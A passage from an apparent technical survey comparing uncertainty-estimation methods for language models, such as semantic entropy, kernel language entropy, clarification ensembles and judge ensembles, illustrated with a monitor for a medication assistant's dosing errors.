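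The entailment model also makes obvious mistakes. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) compared 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." Entailment models gave them an average similarity of only 0.29. OATML's system made the opposite mistake when it grouped "brain" with "central nervous system" in answers about which organ encephalitis inflames.

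How often answers are grouped wrongly depends on the kind of answer. For short factual answers, an audit in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) found the clustering 94% accurate, and most of the errors were refusals that the model had put in separate groups because they were worded differently. *Anchor and Check* (2026) reports that 8% of 200 merged pairs were clearly wrong. On its two sets of short questions, replacing exact matching with entailment lowered the AUROC of every agreement-based method by 1.1 to 2.6 points, so grouping by entailment may not be worthwhile when answers are only a few words long. Wrong merges are more dangerous than needless splits, which only add false alarms, because merging 500 mg with 5,000 mg can hide an overdose.

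Entailment models do much worse on text that isn't prose. In *Functional Entropy* (2026), they put all the sampled programs for a task into one group for more than 80% of Python and SQL prompts, and the resulting scores were close to chance. Grouping the programs by what they do produced far more varied groups. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) covers the structured commands a model uses to operate other software. Entailment gave an AUROC of 0.60 on these commands and exact matching gave 0.75, though on one model and one set of tasks. A medication assistant that places orders through such commands should therefore compare the drug and dose fields directly.

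### Degrees of similarity

Nikitin and colleagues object that semantic entropy treats every difference between groups as total. It separates "apple" from "granny smith" as sharply as from "house". Their alternative, kernel language entropy, starts from a table with one row and one column for each reply, in which every entry measures how similar two replies are. They scale the table so that its diagonal sums to 1 and compute

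$$\mathrm{KLE} = -\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the table's eigenvalues, which here play the part that the group shares play in semantic entropy. If the replies form clean groups, with full similarity inside each group and none between groups, the eigenvalues are exactly the group shares and the two scores are equal. Nikitin and colleagues prove that such a table exists for any grouping. Partial similarity between groups concentrates the eigenvalues and lowers the score.

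The best version uses an entailment model to measure similarity. In each direction, a pair of replies gets 1 point for entailment, 0.5 if the replies are merely compatible and 0 for contradiction. A further formula then spreads similarity along chains of related replies. This version had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in 72% of the 60 combinations. A setting controls how far similarity spreads, and if it is too large, the score falls towards zero for almost any set of replies.

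Nguyen and colleagues drop the groups altogether. With $f(a_i, a_j)$ for the similarity of two replies, their score is

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp\!\left(\frac{f(a_i, a_j)}{\tau}\right)$$

A reply with many close neighbours has a large inner sum and lowers the score, while an isolated reply raises it. The constant $\tau$ sets how much extra weight the closest neighbours get. The similarity $f$ can be word overlap, an entailment score, or the closeness of two embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing a text's meaning. This score outperformed semantic entropy and kernel language entropy on question answering with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3-mini. On Llama-3.1-8B, the version of kernel language entropy that won most often in the tests by Nikitin and colleagues did worse than discrete semantic entropy. The ranking in either paper may not hold for a new model.

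Both methods assume that a small difference in text or meaning is a small difference in what matters. That assumption fails for doses, because the replies with 500 mg and 5,000 mg may differ only by a comma and a zero. Hoche and colleagues took correct answers, changed only the key fact, and found that a general-purpose embedding model still gave the contradictory pairs an average similarity of 0.91. *SAGE* (2026) points out that kernel language entropy built on such embeddings can therefore be low even when the sampled answers are all incompatible with one another.

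Hoche and colleagues conclude that how two answers are compared matters more than the formula that combines the comparisons. They trained their own comparison model on sampled answers that a language model had marked correct or incorrect. It learned to place two correct answers to the same question close together, and a correct and an incorrect one far apart. Using it in existing methods improved results in 120 of 126 settings, and the best combination reached a mean AUROC of 0.76, against 0.68 for the strongest baseline.

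The training assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing. This is reasonable for trivia but false when drugs A, B and C are all correct choices. The false assumption could even be useful for a monitor, because if the grader accepts all three drugs, the comparison model will learn to group them together. But if the grader checked only the drug's name, the model would also learn to ignore the dose.

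### Answers that contain one another

If six replies say "in the 1920s" and four say "in the early 20th century", semantic entropy is 0.67 nats, although the replies don't contradict each other. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2027) uses the one-way entailments that semantic entropy discards. Its method draws an arrow from each specific answer to every more general answer it entails. Each answer that no arrow points to adds the probabilities of all the answers its arrows lead to to its own. The method then scales these totals to sum to 1 and computes their entropy. In the example, "in the 1920s" collects the probability of all ten replies, so the entropy is zero.

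A second factor raises the score when answers contradict each other. The final score is the entropy multiplied by $(1 + \mathrm{InS})$, where $\mathrm{InS}$ is the share of pairs among the most specific answers that contradict each other. Dong and colleagues report gains of up to 7.1 AUROC points over semantic entropy, but little or no gain where few answers contain one another. They tested only short answers.

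The method assumes that a vague answer supports whichever specific answers entail it. If the assistant replies "take drug D" nine times and "take 5,000 mg of drug D" once, the method counts all ten replies as support for the overdose, because the overdose entails the vague advice. The score is then zero, whereas semantic entropy would be 0.33. For the three acceptable drugs, the entailment arrows don't change the score, because no drug entails another. But if the entailment model treats the drugs as contradictory, which is likely when the question asks which one to take, the second factor doubles the score for this harmless variation to 2.18.

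*Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2026) handles vague answers more cautiously. Asked whose coronation a march was written for, a model may answer "queen elizabeth" or "queen elizabeth ii". The method splits the probability of the vague answer between Elizabeth II and any other Queen Elizabeth, so only part of it supports the specific answer.

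The method also accounts for answers that the sample missed. Semantic entropy scales the group probabilities to sum to 1, so it is the same whether the sampled answers account for 80% of the model's probability or only 40%. The new score rises from 1.83 bits in the first case to 2.20 in the second. When Falcon-40B wrongly credited Charles Dickens with a Wilkie Collins character, semantic entropy was zero, but about 20% of the probability lay on answers outside the sample and the new score was 0.47. The new score was also above zero, at 0.28, for a correct answer about astronomy. The gains are modest. On Llama-2-7b, the AUROC changed by between −0.3 and +2.6 points compared with semantic entropy, depending on the question set. The method needs token probabilities and short replies, because any particular long reply is so improbable that nearly everything would count as missed.

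### Grouping by consequence

These repairs don't solve the medication monitor's main problem, which is that drugs A, B and C really differ in meaning. The remedy is to group replies by what would happen if someone acted on them. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) notes that users can define the equivalence relation to fit their needs. *A Mathematical Theory of Pragmatic Information* (2026) formalizes one such definition. Its "pragmatic entropy" groups two meanings together if they lead to the same best action under a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome.

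We can sort the assistant's replies into "safe for this patient" and "unsafe for this patient". All ten replies naming A, B or C are safe, so they form one group and score zero. The second patient's replies still split nine to one and score 0.33. The table compares this with the other methods. For the two similarity methods, we assume a similarity of 1 between replies with the same content and 0.9 between all others. For logical graphs, we assume that any two different answers contradict each other.

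| Score in nats | Drugs A, B and C, split 4/3/3 | 500 mg nine times, 5,000 mg once |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 1.09 | 0.33 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Pairwise similarity, measured from its value for ten identical replies, with $\tau = 1$ | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Logical graph | 2.18 | 0.65 |
| Entropy after grouping into safe and unsafe | 0 | 0.33 |

Only the grouping by consequence ranks the overdose above the harmless choice. Kernel language entropy could do the same, but only if its similarity table listed A, B and C as nearly identical and the two doses as unrelated. Whoever built that table would already have decided what counts as dangerous.

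However, sorting the replies requires knowing which doses are safe for this patient, and with that knowledge the share of unsafe replies is a better score than entropy. Entropy is 0.33 for nine safe replies and one unsafe one, 0.33 again for nine unsafe replies and one safe one, and zero for ten unsafe replies. The share of unsafe replies is 0.1, 0.9 and 1, which is a better measure of the risk in all three cases.

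Entropy over consequences makes more sense when a checker can tell that two replies would have different effects without knowing which is right. The checker can do this by dividing each dose by the drug's usual dose, as in the previous section. If all three drugs are at their usual doses, every ratio is 1 and the score is zero. For drug D, nine replies give a ratio of 1 and one gives 10, so the score is above zero. This method needs a table of usual doses but no judgement about the patient, though it still has that section's false alarms.

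### The charge that this is only clustering

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that most uncertainty methods for language models amount to unsupervised clustering. Clustering algorithms sort data into groups without being given the right answer, and can produce tidy groups that don't correspond to anything real. Chen and colleagues say the uncertainty methods similarly measure how well a model's answers agree with each other, not whether they are true. They add that the scores depend on arbitrary settings and can't be checked against the "true" uncertainty, because no one can observe it.

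Their own measurements used a set of school science questions answered by Qwen2.5-32B, and compared the tenth of questions that each method rated most uncertain. The list from semantic entropy shared about 24% of its questions with the list from a graph-based method and about 15% with the list from P(True) (overlaps of 0.134 and 0.080, calculated as questions on both lists divided by questions on either). Two unrelated rankings would share 10%. An operator who switched methods would therefore send a largely different set of cases to reviewers.

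However, low overlap does not show that any one method is sensitive to its settings. Chen and colleagues cite other work on sensitivity to the number of samples, the temperature and the entailment threshold, including a paper from OATML that reports no particular sensitivity to the details of sampling.

Other measurements suggest that the sensitivity is real but uneven. With the pairwise score, Nguyen and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.78 or 0.79 at a temperature of 1 with 5, 10 or 20 samples, but only 0.68 at a temperature of 2 with 5 samples. Changing the rule for when answers count as the same moved the results by at most 2.6 points on the short answers in *Anchor and Check* and by 15 points on function calls. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), which groups answers by their embeddings, tunes two thresholds for each pair of model and dataset, and the best values varied widely. That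 tuning uses answers already marked right or wrong, so a monitor built this way needs new labels whenever the operator changes the model.

Chen and colleagues argue that engineers may legitimately choose an alarm threshold, but that the underlying score should not vary widely with how the answers were sampled. This is their response to the possible objection that adjustable settings let engineers choose how cautious to be. The distinction is fair, and it matters in practice because the product often dictates the temperature. As the temperature approaches zero, repeated answers become identical, and no method based on sampling can detect uncertainty.

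The comparison with clustering is weaker in implying that no grouping is correct. People can judge whether two replies mean the same thing, and *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) scores clustering methods against groups made by human annotators. A pharmacist can check whether a monitor has grouped together answers that give different doses. P(True) also fits the description badly, since it comes from prompting the model about one answer and involves no grouping. The evidence offered is a plot in which the model's internal states separate by P(True) score, but some separation would be expected for any score a model computes from those states.

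Agreement among answers doesn't make them true, whatever label is used, and OATML acknowledges this for answers that are consistently wrong. Chen and colleagues therefore want researchers to fix the false alarm rate below 0.1% and report how many errors the method still catches, since a high AUROC can come from many easy cases in which the model is wrong and visibly unsure. The medication monitor would need a similar false alarm rate, 0.09%, for half of its alarms to be real.

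Discrete semantic entropy may be unable to raise any alarms under a 0.1% limit on false alarms. The score depends only on group sizes, and ten replies allow only 42 combinations of sizes, so it has at most 42 possible values. It is highest when all ten replies fall into separate groups. If more than 0.1% of harmless questions produce this result, as can easily happen with long answers, any threshold low enough to raise an alarm will produce too many false alarms.

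## Telling several right answers from missing knowledge

The medication assistant's 4/3/3 split among drugs A, B and C has a semantic entropy of 1.09 nats. This value is the same whether all three drugs suit the patient or only drug A does and the assistant is guessing. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026) prove that no score computed from a model's answer probabilities alone can distinguish these cases. They add that the problem doesn't show up in most published tests because nearly all of the test questions have one right answer.

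### When only one answer is right

Let $p^*$ be the true distribution over answers with different meanings, and $p$ the model's own distribution. Tomov and colleagues measure total uncertainty by the cross-entropy between the two, which splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_y p^*(y)\ln p(y) = H(p^*) + \mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \sum_y p^*(y)\ln\frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)}$$

The entropy of the true distribution, $H(p^*)$, is the aleatoric part. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the epistemic part, and it is zero only if the model's distribution equals the true one. If drugs A, B and C are equally right, the aleatoric part for the 4/3/3 split is 1.10 nats and the epistemic part is 0.01 nats. If only drug A is right, the aleatoric part is zero and the epistemic part is $-\ln 0.4 = 0.92$ nats.

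When there is one right answer, $y^*$, the epistemic part is always $-\ln p(y^*)$. Entropy is a good guide to it because high entropy means that no answer, including the right one, has a very high probability. For example, if there are two candidate answers and the entropy is at least 0.5 nats, neither can have a probability above about 80%, so the epistemic part is at least $-\ln 0.8 \approx 0.22$ nats.

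Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee. If the entropy is at most 0.5 nats, the model gives some answer a probability of at least 80%. The epistemic part is at most 0.22 nats if that answer is right and at least $-\ln 0.2 = 1.61$ nats if it is wrong, but the entropy does not show which is the case. Tomov and colleagues therefore use the model's average loss, which can be low only if the model is rarely confidently wrong. If the average loss is 0.2 nats and 80% of predictions have low entropy, their bound guarantees that at least 84% of the low-entropy predictions have an epistemic part of at most 0.22 nats. The repeated tenfold overdose can still be among the other 16%, because the bound limits how common such errors are but does not identify them.

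The same reasoning applies to ensembles. An ensemble's mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of its averaged prediction, so when only one answer is right, high mutual information also implies missing knowledge.

### Why the predictions are not enough

When a question can have several right answers, a score $f(p)$ computed only from the prediction $p$ over $K$ answers cannot determine the epistemic part. If the truth is $p$ itself, the epistemic part is zero. If the only right answer is the one with the lowest predicted probability, the epistemic part is at least $\ln K$, because the smallest of $K$ probabilities is at most $1/K$. The score is the same in both cases because $p$ has not changed. With the 4/3/3 split, the epistemic part is zero if the truth is also 4/3/3, and $-\ln 0.3 = 1.20$ if only drug C is right.

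A similar argument applies to an ensemble, even though it offers more than one distribution. Suppose each of three models always names the same drug, but the drug is different for each model. Their mutual information is $\ln 3$, the highest possible value. If the three drugs are equally right, the averaged prediction matches the truth exactly and its epistemic part is zero. If only one is right, the epistemic part is $\ln 3$, but the mutual information is still $\ln 3$.

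The proof places no limits on what the truth can be, and it does not show that the troublesome cases are common. An engineer who knows that a question has one right answer can go back to using entropy. If the engineer instead knows that three answers are equally right, low entropy becomes the warning sign, because it means the model is leaving out right answers. As Tomov and colleagues point out, the obstacle is not knowing in advance how many answers are right, rather than the fact that several are.

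### Testing the scores on questions with several answers

To measure the epistemic part directly, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with a known $p^*$. They took two existing datasets and reworded each question to ask for a single answer, such as "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" They then searched 65 million passages of English Wikipedia for each answer together with a keyword from the question, and used a language model to check that each matching passage stated the fact. Heat, fuel and oxygen came up 31, 32 and 25 times, which gives them probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. The resulting datasets are MAQA*, with 468 questions, and AmbigQA*, with 2,553.

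The test covered the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B. The ensemble combined the three model families. The table gives the range of each score's concordance across these six models. Concordance is the probability that, of two questions, the one with the higher score also has the larger epistemic part, so 0.5 is chance. TriviaQA, where each question has one accepted answer, is the comparison.

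| Score | TriviaQA | AmbigQA* | MAQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.57–0.67 | 0.52–0.59 |
| Probability of the likeliest single answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.49–0.56 |
| Small neural network reading the model's activations | 0.69–0.80 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Mutual information of the ensemble | 0.85–0.87 | 0.58–0.60 | 0.50–0.51 |

The drop is smaller on AmbigQA*, where the true distributions are less spread out (average entropy is 0.64 nats, compared with 1.11 on MAQA*). Many of the scores did worse than chance on the most ambiguous questions. The proof does not cover the network that reads activations, because activations may contain more information than the answer probabilities do, but in practice that network did little better.

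Larger models made the problem worse. Across four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, the concordance of semantic entropy rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA*. Tomov and colleagues suggest that a small model often lacks the answers and its replies scatter, so high entropy does coincide with missing knowledge. A larger model has learned more of the right answers and may spread its replies over them. If so, a monitor tuned on a weak model could get worse when the operator upgrades to a stronger one.

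### Whether Wikipedia counts are a fair truth

These results depend on treating a fact's frequency in text as its true probability. One argument for this is that a language model learns to predict its training text, so an ideal model would reproduce the frequencies in that text. Tomov and colleagues also repeated the counts on two other large text collections and got similar distributions. For Gemma 3 12B, the concordance of semantic entropy on MAQA* was between 0.53 and 0.55 whichever of the three collections was used. But they acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach these frequencies as their training data grows.

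For a safety monitor, the larger difficulty is that how often people mention an answer does not determine how right it is. Asked to name one princess in *Frozen*, a model can correctly say Elsa or Anna, and Wikipedia supports Elsa 188 times and Anna 91 times. A model that always says Elsa is never wrong, yet the epistemic part of its uncertainty is about 0.9 nats under the researchers' rule that an answer missing from the samples gets a probability of 0.01. A model that says Elsa half the time, Anna a quarter of the time and a wrong name the rest of the time scores only about 0.3 nats. Similarly, an assistant that always recommends drug A when B and C would also work is harmless, but this measure would treat it as badly informed.

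The impossibility proof holds despite this objection. We can replace the divergence with the share of replies that are wrong, which is zero for the 4/3/3 split if all three drugs are suitable and 60% if only drug A is. The model's probabilities are the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from them which share is correct. The near-chance results on MAQA* are less secure, because they measure how well a score tracks the distance from Wikipedia's frequencies, while a monitor for wrong answers needs a test that accepts any right answer.

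### Spotting wrong answers instead

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) built such a test from 539 triplets of questions on matching topics. Each triplet has a question with one right answer, a question with several, and an ambiguous question that lacks a key fact. One question with several right answers is "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," which was adapted from a request for both. GPT-5 wrote the questions, and people checked them and rewrote many of the ambiguous ones. The three models tested were instruction-tuned and came from the same families that Tomov and colleagues used.

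Their measure, the prediction-rejection ratio, tracks how much the accuracy of the remaining answers improves as those with the highest uncertainty scores are discarded. Discarding at random gives 0 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the best score in each family of methods, as a range over the three models. Token-probability methods use the probabilities of the generated words, consistency methods compare sampled answers, and hybrid methods, including semantic entropy, do both. Verbalized methods ask the model how likely its answer is to be right.

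| Family | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer plus ambiguous | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.57–0.61 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.41–0.52 | 0.38–0.54 |
| Consistency | 0.47–0.68 | 0.47–0.61 | 0.38–0.59 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Hybrid | 0.58–0.74 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.43–0.66 | 0.39–0.55 |
| Verbalized | 0.43–0.57 | 0.20–0.40 | 0.37–0.56 | 0.26–0.44 |

Having several right answers lowered scores much less here than on MAQA*. Semantic entropy scored 0.53 to 0.61 on questions with one right answer and 0.48 to 0.64 on those with several, and with Llama it scored slightly higher on the second group. The different target probably explains much of the contrast with MAQA*, since a model is no longer penalised for favouring one right answer over another.

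The result still doesn't show that a monitor with a single threshold would be reliable. If a question has $N$ equally good answers, even a perfect model gives each a probability of $1/N$, so the simplest token-probability score rises to $\ln N$. Ranking only questions that have several answers partly cancels this increase. But a real monitor would also compare them with questions that have one answer, and none of the four settings mixes these two kinds without also adding ambiguous questions.

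The ambiguous questions lowered most of the scores. The right response was to ask for clarification, but the models did so only 0% to 3.5% of the time, so nearly every answer counted as an error. The prompt may have contributed by telling the models to provide only a short answer. If a model settles on one reading of an ambiguous question, it will give the same answer every time, and an uncertainty score based on consistency will be low. Of the four families of methods, asking the model for its confidence ranked first with Qwen, where it scored 0.56, second with Gemma and last with Llama.

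Goloburda and colleagues point out that each source of uncertainty calls for a different response. Missing knowledge is a reason to look something up or decline to answer, several right answers are a reason to offer a choice, and an ambiguous question is a reason to ask for details. An operator cannot work out from a single score which response is needed.

### Asking for the whole list

We can't tell from the model's predictions how many answers are right, so a remedy has to get that information from somewhere else. The simplest option is to reword the question so that it has one right answer. *MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024), the source of the questions behind MAQA* and the triplets, asked models to list every correct answer. A model that knows the fire triangle can then give the same three components each time.

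Uncertainty scores remained useful on questions with several right answers, although some got worse. With Llama 3 8B, the highest token probability at the start of each answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.82 on factual questions with one answer and 0.70 on those with several. With Mistral 7B, the entropy at the same point had an AUROC of 0.69 on both. Yang and colleagues also found that agreement between repeated responses predicted correctness across models and tasks. On reasoning tasks, however, models became overconfident after giving their first answer.

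The medication assistant could list every suitable drug with its dose, so its answers would no longer vary with the choice between A, B and C. This adds the assumption that only one complete list is right. A list that leaves out drug C would still look like a disagreement, even though the patient could safely take A or B.

### Clarifying the question

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, use a language model to write several possible clarifications of a question. They add each one to the question in turn and collect the monitored model's answers. If $C$ is the clarification and $Y$ the answer to question $x$, the entropy of the combined answers splits into

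$$H(Y \mid x) = I(Y;C \mid x) + \mathbb{E}_C\big[H(Y \mid x, C)\big]$$

This is the formula for mutual information in an ensemble, with clarifications in place of models, but Hou and colleagues interpret disagreement in the opposite way. The term $I(Y;C \mid x)$ measures how much the answers depend on what the question meant, and they treat it as aleatoric uncertainty. They estimate epistemic uncertainty as the average entropy that remains after clarification.

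Suppose someone asks for a dose of drug D without saying whether the patient is an adult or a child. If the assistant always replies 500 mg for adults and 100 mg for children, and the two clarifications are equally likely, the total entropy is 0.69 nats, and clarifying the question removes all of it. If the assistant doesn't know the doses and guesses evenly between 500 mg and 100 mg for both groups, the total is still 0.69 nats, but clarification removes none of it. The answer probabilities for the original question are the same in both cases. The method separates the cases by also using the clarifying model's list of what the question might mean and the answers to each version.

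Clarification does not help with drugs A, B and C. The question is already clear, so no clarification picks out one drug, and the full 1.09 nats count as epistemic. This follows from Hou and colleagues' stated assumption that ambiguous input is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty. They concede that their second term departs from the usual meaning of "epistemic". An operator could add a preference to the question, such as asking for the cheapest suitable drug, but this works only if somebody has a preference.

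Discarding the uncertainty that clarification removes would also be dangerous. If the assistant does not know whether the patient is a child, it may recommend an adult dose. In *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) object to calling this uncertainty aleatoric, because aleatoric uncertainty is supposed to be irreducible and asking the user a question would reduce it. They argue that the boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what the system can do to learn more. A monitor could sensibly use the first term to decide when the assistant should ask a question.

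*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) keeps the clarifications but replaces the entropy with a spectral one, which uses the same formula as kernel language entropy and computes similarities from embeddings. The epistemic part is the entropy of the answers to each clarified question, averaged over those questions. The aleatoric part is how much the entropy increases from that average when all the answers are pooled. With up to ten clarifications and ten answers to each, one question can require 100 answers.

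On a set of deliberately ambiguous instructions, the aleatoric part detected ambiguity with an AUROC of 0.86 for both models tested, compared with about 0.70 to 0.72 for Hou and colleagues' method. On 200 natural questions the gain was smaller, from 0.63 to 0.69 with Phi-4 and from 0.60 to just over 0.60 with Llama 4 Maverick. Walha and colleagues used only the total of the two parts to predict wrong answers, so their experiments do not show that the epistemic part alone is a better alarm. The outside information is the same as before, apart from the embeddings, so three suitable drugs would still count as missing knowledge.

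### Telling the monitor which questions are ambiguous

A more direct approach is to give the monitor a label that marks each question as ambiguous or clear. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) trained small networks to predict errors from uncertainty scores, with one network for ambiguous questions and another for clear ones. The label determines which network to use. It can come from human annotators or from a second predictor, which estimates the probability of ambiguity and uses it to blend the two networks. This approach can learn to treat the same entropy differently on ambiguous and clear questions, but it needs examples labeled for both ambiguity and correctness.

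With Qwen3-14B on the AmbigQA questions, semantic entropy alone had a prediction-rejection ratio of 0.42. Adding the dataset's ambiguity labels raised this to 0.47, and adding predicted labels instead raised it to 0.51. When all six uncertainty scores were used together, adding labels raised the ratio only from 0.56 to between 0.57 and 0.58.

Predicted labels surprisingly beat the reference labels, even though the predictor's AUROC for ambiguity was only about 0.7 on AmbigQA and 0.6 on TriviaQA. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that this is because a probability is more informative than a yes-or-no label. Alternatively, the predictor may have learned something about how hard a question is. On TriviaQA, the weakest of the six scores rose from 0.20 to 0.57 with predicted labels but stayed at 0.20 with the reference labels, so ambiguity as labelled cannot account for that gain. The researchers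 also chose their settings using the same questions on which they report results, and they acknowledge that this may make the results optimistic.

The reference labels helped most on a set of 100 yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence, where the ratio for all six scores rose from 0.50 to 0.97. Both "yes" and "no" counted as correct on the ambiguous questions, so the label nearly revealed whether the answer was right. If a pharmacist labeled a case as having several acceptable drugs, the label could help the medication monitor in a similar way, but it would not show whether the dose was correct.

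### Showing the model another answer

In 2024, Yadkori and colleagues proposed iterative prompting, which needs no labels. It adds a possible answer to the prompt and asks the question again. If the model has learned the true distribution, the added answer should hardly change its responses, but a model that is guessing may copy it. The score is the mutual information between successive answers. The impossibility proof for functions of $p$ does not rule out this method, because the score depends on how the model's answers change when the prompt changes.

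Iterative prompting has a weak point: it assumes that a model is hard to sway when it knows the answer. An assistant may have learned the right dose and still defer to a wrong one in the prompt. Tomov and colleagues consider the assumption unrealistic. In their test, iterative prompting did well on TriviaQA, with a concordance of 0.69 to 0.90, but its concordance on MAQA* was 0.53 to 0.60, about the same as semantic entropy. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested it with Qwen3-14B and got poor results on both kinds of question, with a prediction-rejection ratio of 0.01 on AmbigQA and 0.20 on TriviaQA. How well the method works may therefore depend heavily on the model and the implementation, even when only one answer is right.

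Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, also show the model an answer, but they first train it on pairs of answers so that its reaction can be interpreted precisely. They start with a model that predicts a coin will land heads half the time, either because it knows the coin is fair or because it cannot tell which side the coin favours. Training data with only one flip per coin cannot distinguish these cases, however many coins it includes. Two flips per coin can, because two flips of a fair coin match 50% of the time, while two flips of a coin with a 90% bias in either direction match 82% of the time.

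In the medication example, the equivalent is to ask two pharmacists independently about each patient. Suppose the first pharmacist's answers across many similar patients are half drug A and half drug B. If both drugs suit every patient and the pharmacists choose at random, the first answer says nothing about the second. If each patient can take only one of the drugs, the two answers always match. A model that has not learned to tell the patients apart can still learn this pattern, and it will change its prediction of the second answer once it is shown the first. Johnson and colleagues call this cheating, and measure it for an answer $y$ to a question $x$ by

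$$V(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)\,\big[\,p(y \mid y, x) - p(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

Here $p(y \mid y, x)$ is the probability the model gives to $y$ when given $y$ as the other expert's answer. When both drugs are suitable, the score for drug A is $0.5 \times (0.5 - 0.5) = 0$. When only one is suitable, it is $0.5 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.25$. The trained model can compute this score by itself, by treating its own answer as an expert's.

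The method works because the chance that two independent experts both answer $y$ is the square of the true probability of $y$. The average of this square over patients the model cannot tell apart exceeds the square of the average probability by the variance of the true probabilities. Johnson and colleagues prove that the score equals this variance if the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, meaning that they match the actual frequencies. The second answer thus provides information that a single distribution lacks. The guarantee is weaker than the one the impossibility proof rules out, because it holds on average over cases the model cannot tell apart and not for every possible truth.

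The method needs pairs of independent expert answers to the same question, which ordinary text rarely contains. The proof also requires calibrated predictions, which training encourages but does not ensure. Johnson and colleagues tested the method on ambiguous images, an artificial language and a navigation task, where it outperformed existing techniques. These settings are much simpler than open-ended medical advice.

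The score also measures missing knowledge, whether or not that knowledge matters for safety. Suppose one hospital stocks only drug A, another stocks only drug B, and both drugs are safe for everyone. Two pharmacists at the same hospital will always agree, so a model that isn't given the patient's hospital gets a score of 0.25, the same as if one of the drugs were unsuitable. If every pharmacist instead works from a table with the same tenfold error, the model learns to predict the overdose with certainty and the score is zero.

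## Measuring disagreement between models on the right quantity

Several models' answers give a monitor more information than one model's, but models can disagree about matters that don't affect safety, such as which of several suitable drugs to name. An operator therefore has to choose which of the models' predictions to compare.

### How an ensemble is formed

The most thorough way to form an ensemble is to train the whole network several times. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) trained five models with different starting weights, each on its own random sample of the data. A method that needs less compute is to share most of the network and train several output layers. Another is to train one network and sample its weights, for example by switching off random units on each pass. Gillis and Trappenberg rate full separate training as the best of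 these for measuring uncertainty, though it is also among the most compute-intensive. Operators who cannot train models can ask several existing language models to judge the same output.

Training pushes the members of an ensemble to agree on the training data but does little to make them agree elsewhere. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) studies reward models, which learn to score an AI system's behaviour. It reports that the training data barely constrained the scores in unfamiliar situations, and that single networks gave some of these situations spuriously high scores.

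Suppose every good reply in a judge's training data is both correct and polite. One ensemble member may learn to score correctness and another politeness, and both will fit the data. They will then disagree about a curt reply that gives the right drug dose, where the disagreement is harmless, and about a polite reply that recommends a tenfold overdose, where it matters for safety. The size of the disagreement does not distinguish the two cases.

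### Three judges

Suppose three language models judge replies from the medication assistant. For each reply, each model gives an overall quality score out of 10 and estimates the probability that following the reply would harm the patient.

| | Overall scores | Standard deviation | Harm probabilities | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | 2, 5, 8 | 2.4 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.013 | 0.005 |
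| Reply 2 | 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 0.01, 0.60, 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

Reply 1 might be correct but blunt, and the judges might differ only over how much bluntness matters. In reply 2, one judge may have spotted a dose that the others overlooked, but given the reply a 5 anyway because the explanation was clear. If the monitor measures disagreement between the overall scores, any threshold that flags reply 2 also flags reply 1. Measuring disagreement between the harm probabilities correctly ranks reply 2 above reply 1.

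A majority vote on the harm probabilities would pass reply 2, because two of the three judges put the risk far below one half. Using the highest probability, 0.60, would catch it but would also raise an alarm whenever a single judge misreads a unit. The right choice depends on how severe the harm would be and how often a lone dissenter is correct, which an operator can learn only from labelled cases. The monitor needs the level of the probabilities as well as their spread, because if all three judges gave 0.60, their disagreement would be zero even though each probability is above one half.

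### From parameters to predictions

Researchers who choose training data have worked out a more general version of this idea. In active learning, an algorithm decides which unlabelled inputs are worth paying someone to label. Let $\psi$ be the quantity we want to learn about. The expected information gain from labelling an input $x$ is the average amount by which its label $y$ would reduce the entropy of $\psi$:

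$$\mathrm{EIG}_\psi(x) = H[p(\psi)] - \mathbb{E}_{p(y \mid x)}\big[H[p(\psi \mid x, y)]\big]$$

If $\psi$ is the model's full set of parameters, $\theta$, the result is BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), which for an ensemble is the mutual information from the opening section:

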